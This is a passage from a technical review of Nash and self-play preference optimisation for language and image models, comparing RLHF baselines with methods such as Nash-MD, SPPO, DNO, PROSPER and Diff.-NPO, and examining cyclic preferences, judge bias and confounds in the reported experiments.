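The opponent is a complete conversation that the current policy produced from the same initial prompt. It starts there rather than at x because a good reply should lead to a conversation that beats even those that never passed through x. Since x contains the whole dialogue so far, the value network has the history that a robot's critic is missing.

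With exact values, the last policy converges to the game's only equilibrium. After t rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium, summed over the conversation, is at most 32HB²/(τ²(t + 1)), where H is the number of turns and B bounds the size of the Q values. For ten turns, τ = 0.1 and B = 1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 3.2 million rounds.

The experiments separate the effect of judging the whole history from the effect of using scalar scores more cleanly than the last-quarter test does. One baseline, multi-turn RLHF, uses the same optimisation method as MTPO but with a Bradley–Terry reward model that scores the complete conversation. Other baselines learn from judgements of single turns. In the main task, one small language model plays a teacher and another plays a student who likes to learn in a particular way. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, supplies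 the preferences.

Judging whole conversations helped RLHF, the scalar method. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, multi-turn RLHF won 82% of its comparisons with RLHF trained on single-turn judgements when the teacher had three billion parameters, and 55% when the teacher had 770 million. In a separate evaluation with a smaller judge, Nash-MD trained on single-turn judgements won only 37% of its comparisons with RLHF trained on the same kind of judgement. Lang and colleagues suggest that the single-turn preference model was inaccurate and that Nash-MD moved further from the reference policy by optimising for that model's errors.

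A version of MTPO that mixes in the reference policy, as Nash-MD does, beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons with the smaller teacher and 86% with the larger one, again as judged by Gemini Ultra. With the smaller judge, it won 59% of comparisons. Both methods used complete conversations, so access to history can't explain this lead. Lang and colleagues attribute it to preferences that no reward function generated, but they didn't measure how far those preferences depart from a scalar score.

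Their second task casts doubt on that explanation. A car dealer negotiates with a customer, and the true reward is the sale price. The researchers generated preferences from the prices with a Bradley–Terry model, so a scalar reward could represent them exactly. MTPO with a learned preference model still averaged 58.6, against 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF. The researchers suggest that the preference model may generalise better, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the label counts in the previous section. MTPO averaged slightly less, 57.1, when it used the exact preferences instead of the learned ones. The learned model can't contain more information about prices than the rule that produced its labels, so some differences of this size must come from details of training.

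Lang and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The policies were small, the students and customers were simulated, and no humans rated the conversations.

Long tasks with tools can bring back the missing-history problem. An agent that calls many outside programs may keep only a summary of the results, and Lang and colleagues' formulation allows the state to be such a summary. If the agent deletes a file early on and the summary omits this, neither a reward model nor a preference model given only summaries can penalise the deletion. Both could do so with the full log. The policy would also need a record of the deletion to restore the file later.

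## What the language-model experiments test

Swamy and colleagues trained no language models, so the evidence for training language models on win rates comes from later work. Later researchers usually report that a policy trained on win rates wins more comparisons than its rivals. But those wins may come from newer training data, a better judge or a weaker penalty rather than from better handling of cyclic or noisy preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured cycles most clearly, and in their study most of the gain over a reward-based method remained when the opponent was fixed.

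### Two tournaments between trained policies

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size, about three billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons where the human raters were confident, the preference model matched their choices about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. So dropping the scalar score did not reduce accuracy here, even though a preference model has more to learn from the same labels. The Nash methods were therefore trained with a slightly more accurate model than the reward model.

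Every policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline and the Nash methods both generated new responses at each step, so neither had fresher data. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model not used in training, then compared 14 policies in pairs. Each win rate comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The table shows how the results vary with the starting model's weight in the opponent.

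| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Plain self-play, the closest of these to Swamy and colleagues' method, was level with RLHF. The best Nash-MD policy won 60% of its comparisons with RLHF, but it is the best of several settings. Win rates at neighbouring weights go from 60% to 52% to 56%. These changes are larger than the judge's sampling error, so separate training runs probably differ by several points. Munos and colleagues also chose a KL coefficient of 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the Nash methods. Rewards and win rates are on different scales, so it is hard to tell which penalty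 was stricter. They say they did not set out to show that one approach is superior and did not tune the methods heavily.

A single ranking of the 14 policies, with the best Nash-MD policy at the top, fits all 91 pairings apart from differences within the margin of error. Preferences between individual summaries could still be cyclic, but this tournament provides no evidence that cycles explain why Nash-MD won.

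The fixed-opponent policy's results suggest another explanation. It was trained to maximize its win rate against the starting model, adjusted for the KL penalties. When Munos and colleagues measured this quantity with the preference model used in training, the policy scored 0.933, lower than any other trained policy. The best Nash-MD policy scored 0.986, so the fixed-opponent policy had not come close to maximizing its own objective. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the preference model, but overfitting should have raised its score under that model. More likely, it soon won nearly every comparison with its weak opponent and learned little from such predictable results. In that case, a stronger opponent would speed up learning even if every rater ranked the summaries in the same order.

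Formenti and colleagues ran a much smaller tournament, in which the Nash-trained policy came last. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same 2,000 prompts. They trained one with Nash-MD and another as the leader in a Stackelberg game with the same preference model. They trained the third to give responses on which five preference models would agree, rather than responses that would be preferred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model standing in for human raters, then compared the three policies' answers on 500 new prompts, judging each pair 11 times. The Nash policy won 45.1% of its comparisons with each rival, and the other two split theirs 50.7% to 49.3%.

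With 500 prompts, the margin of error is at most 4.4 points, so the Nash policy was probably worse than both rivals. But another training run could give a different result, especially since the Nash run lasted only 63 updates. An exact minimax winner can't lose to any policy under the preferences it was computed from, so the Nash policy must have lost because of incomplete training, the KL penalty, or differences between the learned preference model and the judge. Formenti and colleagues included neither the starting model nor a policy trained with a reward model, so their tournament can't show whether Nash training improved the model or is better than RLHF.

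### Training in rounds on fresh responses

Most later methods avoid full reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt, a judge compares them, and the developer fits the policy to the results with a loss similar to DPO's or IPO's.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) is an influential example. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classes it as a special case of Nash learning in which the current policy is its own reference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, describe how it works. The judge is usually PairRM, the small pairwise model mentioned earlier. For each response y, the developer averages the judge's verdicts against the policy's other responses to estimate the margin m(y, πₜ), and then minimises the average of

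(log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η × m(y, πₜ))².

This pushes the policy towards the multiplicative update described earlier, πₜ(y) × exp(η × m(y, πₜ)). The exact update also divides by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. SPPO leaves this constant out, an approximation that is accurate when the steps are small.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as the judge. DNO compares the policy's responses with one another and with GPT-4's own answers, and uses only pairs with a large margin. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 7% to 33%.

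That gain is measured against the starting model, so it combines the effects of GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's judgements, repeated fresh data and the game-based objective. Using only pairs with large margins may also hide cycles. If each rater is consistent, a three-way cycle always includes a pair decided by a majority of two-thirds or less, which a strict filter would remove.

Most of the Munos team worked at Google DeepMind, and Rosset and colleagues worked at Microsoft Research. The Microsoft group favors win rates, arguing that scores can't express cyclic preferences and that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, which makes its errors easier to exploit. They train in large batches because, they argue, earlier game-based methods needed too many samples. The papers don't show that either company uses win-rate rewards to train its products.

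Fresh data confound many experiments that use DPO as a baseline. In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed dataset, so it gets no feedback on mistakes that appear only after training has changed the policy. A method that collects new preference comparisons every round does get that feedback, so if it beats DPO, the cause could be the data, the win-rate objective or both. A fair baseline would train a reward model or DPO on equally fresh comparisons from the same judge.

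Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) include such a baseline in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They train diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing random noise. In each round, the current model makes eight images for a prompt, and five automatic scorers rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser of a training pair. Both their method (Diff.-NPO) and the online DPO baseline learn from fresh pairs.

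The loss for both methods is

−log σ(β × [ℓ(π) − γ × ℓ(π₀) − (1 − γ) × ℓ(πₜ)]),

where σ is the logistic function, ℓ(π) is the log of the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities under π, π₀ is the original model and πₜ is the model from the previous round. With γ = 1 this is online DPO, and with γ = 0 it is pure self-play. Hu and colleagues found that γ = ½ worked best overall. They measured each model's win rate against the original model, averaged over the five scorers.

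| Image generator and test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Parti-Prompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSV2 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| SDXL, HPSV2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

Diff.-NPO had the higher average in all six tests, by 1.5 to 5 points. The gain can't come from handling cycles among the eight images, because the average rank gives each image a single number. Within a batch, this number orders the images by their average win rate across the five scorers, so it is a Borda score. The two losses differ only in their reference, where Diff.-NPO partly replaces the original model with the previous round's. This lets the policy move further from the original over several rounds. Running DPO with a weaker penalty would test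 whether that explains the gain.

The five scorers were also used to evaluate the results, so a policy that exploited their errors would look better than it was. Even by these scores, the gain on SDXL was uneven. Diff.-NPO scored slightly lower than online DPO on all three sets of prompts under CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text.

Hu and colleagues also point out a mismatch in another round-based method, iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO). Its squared loss assumes that the judge's labels are random, so that a response preferred 60% of the time is the recorded winner in 60% of comparisons. In practice, developers often label the higher-scoring response as the winner every time. A 60% preference and a 95% preference then look the same in the training data, and the loss pushes the policy equally hard in both cases, even though the method is derived from win rates.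 When Hu and colleagues put the squared loss into Diff.-NPO, its CLIP-judged win rate against the original model fell from 60.3% to 54.8%.

### Where the preferences could be cyclic

PairRM can represent cycles, but it reads both responses together, so comparing every pair among K responses takes a number of model runs that grows like K². The general preference model (GPM) can also represent cycles and is cheaper. It turns each response into a vector v(y) and sets the log-odds of y beating y' to

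s(y, y') = v(y)ᵀ W v(y'),

where W is a matrix for which swapping the two responses reverses the sign. The model has to read each response only once, and the comparisons that follow are simple arithmetic.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPM cannot always represent a common pattern, in which one excellent response beats several weaker ones that form a cycle. With two-dimensional vectors, a response beats those less than half a turn from it in a fixed direction. Responses in a cycle must surround the centre, so they cannot all lie within half a turn of a single response in that direction. Vectors with four or more dimensions can represent some of these patterns, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles for which no response can beat every member.

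Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds a scalar score:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y').

It uses the fact that any set of log-odds can be split into differences between scores and a cyclic part that averages to zero for each response. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.4 for c over a, which correspond to win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%. Averaging each response's log-odds, with 0 for its comparison with itself, gives scores of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and −0.2 for c. A Bradley–Terry model would have only these scores. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves 0.8 for each step around the cycle, so these preferences are mostly cyclic.

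On RewardBench 2, a test of whether models score good answers above bad ones, HRC did better than both the Bradley–Terry model and GPM. Huang and colleagues report, for example, a 1.23% improvement with the small model Gemma-2B-it. They also highlight HRC's results on prompts with several equally good answers. These gains are evidence that HRC is a better preference model, but handling ties well is different from handling cycles. The advantage over GPM suggests that a plain ranking explains much of the preferences. Huang and colleagues used synthetic data to compare the models on a mixture of rankings and cycles.

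They then trained policies with dynamic self-play preference optimisation (DSPPO), a version of SPPO that starts with the scalar part of the preferences and adds the cyclic part later. With Gemma-2B-it as the preference model, the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 46.8%. Both were well above those of SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model or GPM. The Bradley–Terry version is a useful baseline because it also trains on the policy's own fresh responses. But HRC with DSPPO differs from that baseline in both the preference model and the training schedule, so comparing the two does not show how much the cyclic part contributes.

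Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the claim about cycles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using Qwen3-14B as the judge, which they had found often had cyclic preferences. Their training method, PROSPER, is designed for policies judged on several criteria. In the main baseline, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), a judge scores each response alone on every checklist item, and the scores are combined into one reward. The researchers rebuilt RLCF with PROSPER's optimiser, so a difference in results can't be due to the optimiser. It could still be due to the judging, because PROSPER's judge compares two responses instead of scoring each alone.

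The experiments also include two simpler versions of PROSPER. In one, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single verdict. In the other, the opponent is always the starting model. GPT-5 mini, which supplied none of the training preferences, judged the responses on the benchmarks.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
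| starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The most informative version uses a fixed opponent, which gives each response a fixed score on each item, so it can't respond to cycles within an item. Yet it achieves 70% to 80% of PROSPER's gain over RLCF on each of the four measures. The adaptive opponent adds the rest, between 0.6 and 4.2 points. Some of that may come from handling cycles, but a harder opponent could also have made the comparisons more informative, as in Munos and colleagues' experiment.

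The adaptive opponent was also weak. For each prompt, it could only change the weights of two responses drawn from the starting model, so a stronger opponent might have made more of a difference. Zhang and colleagues could test whether cycles matter by checking whether the adaptive opponent helped more on prompts where the judge's preferences were cyclic.

### Confident verdicts on equivalent answers

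In *S-SPPO*, Chen and colleagues studied a kind of judge error that affects SPPO. They argue that if two responses mean the same thing, the judge should give each about a 50% chance of winning. They used a separate language model to score how similar two responses are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The judge, PairRM, often favored one response by a large margin even when the pair scored above 0.9. Chen and colleagues describe the choice of winner between answers with the same meaning as arbitrary.

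SPPO uses the size of each margin as a training target, so an overconfident verdict strongly changes the probabilities of two answers that a user might find equally useful. Both answers come from the policy, so such pairs can become more common as training makes its responses more alike. Chen and colleagues report that standard SPPO performed worse as training went on, which they attribute to overconfident verdicts.

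Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the margin according to the similarity S:

corrected margin = (1 − S) × original margin.

If the judge gives one response a 90% chance of beating another and the two have a similarity of 0.95, the corrected chance is 52%. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, S-SPPO reached a win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 47.5% after adjustment for length.

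The correction makes sense when the judge is reacting to trivial differences in wording. But very similar answers can still differ in an important way. Two solutions to a sum may share every word except the final number, and two sets of medical instructions may differ only in the word "not". The judge is then right to strongly prefer one, and the correction would remove most of that preference.

Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected preferences still define a game of the same kind, because similarity is the same in both directions. The game's solution can change, though. A response that beats all others still does so after the correction, unless its similarity to one of them is exactly 1, but cycles are more sensitive. Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a, so the minimax winner picks each a third of the time. If a and b have a similarity of 0.5 and c is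 unlike either, the corrected minimax winner picks a and b 40% of the time each and c 20%. Under the original preferences, this corrected winner wins only 40% of its comparisons with a. The correction therefore helps only if the original margin between a and b was wrong.

These results count against the idea that self-play is naturally robust to a noisy judge, since training needed an added correction to stay stable. They don't show that a reward model would do better, since one trained on PairRM's judgments would be exposed to the same errors.

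### Five questions about the designs

The table compares the studies on the features that matter most for the robustness claims. For Rosset and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, the answers describe the main benchmark results.

| Study | Were the training preferences shown to be cyclic? | Was noise added or measured? | Did a reward-based baseline train on fresh samples? | Was the judge independent of the training signal? | Were humans asked? |
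|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD | no | only the accuracy of the learned models | yes | yes | for the training labels |
| Rosset and colleagues, DNO | no | no | the comparison is with the starting model | doubtful, both were GPT-4 models | no |
| Huang and colleagues, HRC and DSPPO | in synthetic data | no | yes, SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues, S-SPPO | no | yes, confident verdicts on similar answers | the main comparison is with SPPO | yes | no |
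| Zhang and colleagues, PROSPER | yes, in the AI judge | reduced by averaging, not measured | yes, rebuilt in the same training pipeline | yes for the benchmarks, no for direct win rates | no |
| Hu and colleagues, Diff.-NPO | no, average ranks rule out cycles within a batch | no | yes, online DPO | no | no |
| Formenti and colleagues, tournament | no | disagreement between preference models | no reward-based baseline | no, it stood in for the raters | no |

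No row in the table combines cyclic human preferences, a reward-based baseline with fresh data, and human judges of the results. Noise is even less well covered. None of these comparisons flips a known share of the labels and trains both kinds of policy on the noisy labels, as a test like Swamy and colleagues' robot experiment would.

Using a separate judge can change the result a lot. In Munos and colleagues' tournament, self-play scored 0.74 against RLHF under the preference model used in training, but its win rate was 49% when PaLM 2 was the judge. The first figure includes an adjustment for the KL penalties, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is consistent with self-play exploiting errors in the preference model it trained on. PROSPER beat RLCF in about two-thirds of the comparisons made by Zhang and colleagues' judge, but that judge also supplied PROSPER's training preferences,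 so the benchmark results from GPT-5 mini are better evidence.

An independent AI judge can still share the training judge's biases, because many language models rate the same features of an answer highly. Rosset and colleagues report that AlpacaEval win rates correlate at 0.93 to 0.98 with scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. This supports using AlpacaEval to compare models in general, but the correlation may be weaker among models trained to score well with a judge like AlpacaEval's.

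### Length, style and a single opponent

Many judges favour long answers, and under self-play even a small bias can make a policy's answers much longer. If the longer of two similar answers usually wins, the policy learns to write longer ones. Its next opponent then writes longer answers too, and adding more text still wins. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. Arena-Hard has a similar adjustment for style features such as formatting.

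Zhang and colleagues' results show why these adjustments are needed. RLCF raised the plain AlpacaEval score from 37.1 to 41.4 but lowered the length-controlled score from 25.3 to 17.2, so longer answers probably explain its apparent gain. The bias also appears outside reward-based training. The single-verdict version of PROSPER improved on the starting model on plain Arena-Hard, from 42.4 to 44.2, but fell below it after the adjustment for style, from 44.2 to 42.0. Full PROSPER still beat both RLCF and the starting model after either adjustment, though its lead over the starting model on Arena-Hard shrank from 6.8 points to 1.9.

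IFEval doesn't need a judge, because a program can check whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. The starting model scored 71.2, RLCF 67.8 and PROSPER 69.5. The version of PROSPER with a fixed opponent scored 73.8, the best of the five models, so the adaptive opponent made the policy worse on this test. Zhang and colleagues included IFEval mainly to check that training had not damaged other abilities. The differences are small, but they suggest that scoring well with the judge is not quite the same as following instructions.

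A win rate against one opponent also can't test the minimax winner's main guarantee, which is about the opponent that does best against it. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. As the earlier a, b, c example showed, the policy with the highest win rate against a fixed opponent can still lose most of its comparisons with another policy.

Similarly, in Munos and colleagues' tournament, RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model (99.0%, compared with 98.2% for the best Nash-MD policy), but that Nash-MD policy won 60% of its direct comparisons with RLHF. A benchmark with the starting model as the only opponent would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

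The full tournament also gives a rough measure of each method's worst case. The best Nash-MD policy beat all 13 of its rivals, with a lowest win rate of 53%. The lowest win rates for RLHF and self-play were 40% and 41%, both against that Nash-MD policy. So mixing the starting model into the opponent was associated with a better worst case, while self-play alone was hardly more robust than RLHF.

Even this understates the danger, because nobody trained those rivals to find a particular policy's weaknesses. A direct test would freeze each policy and train a new opponent to beat it, using the same computing budget each time. An independent judge, preferably human, would then compare their answers, so that the opponent couldn't win just by exploiting the preference model. If win-rate training is more robust in the minimax sense, the new opponent should win less often against the Nash-trained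 policy than against the reward-trained one. In that case, the difference should also be largest on prompts where people's preferences are cyclic.
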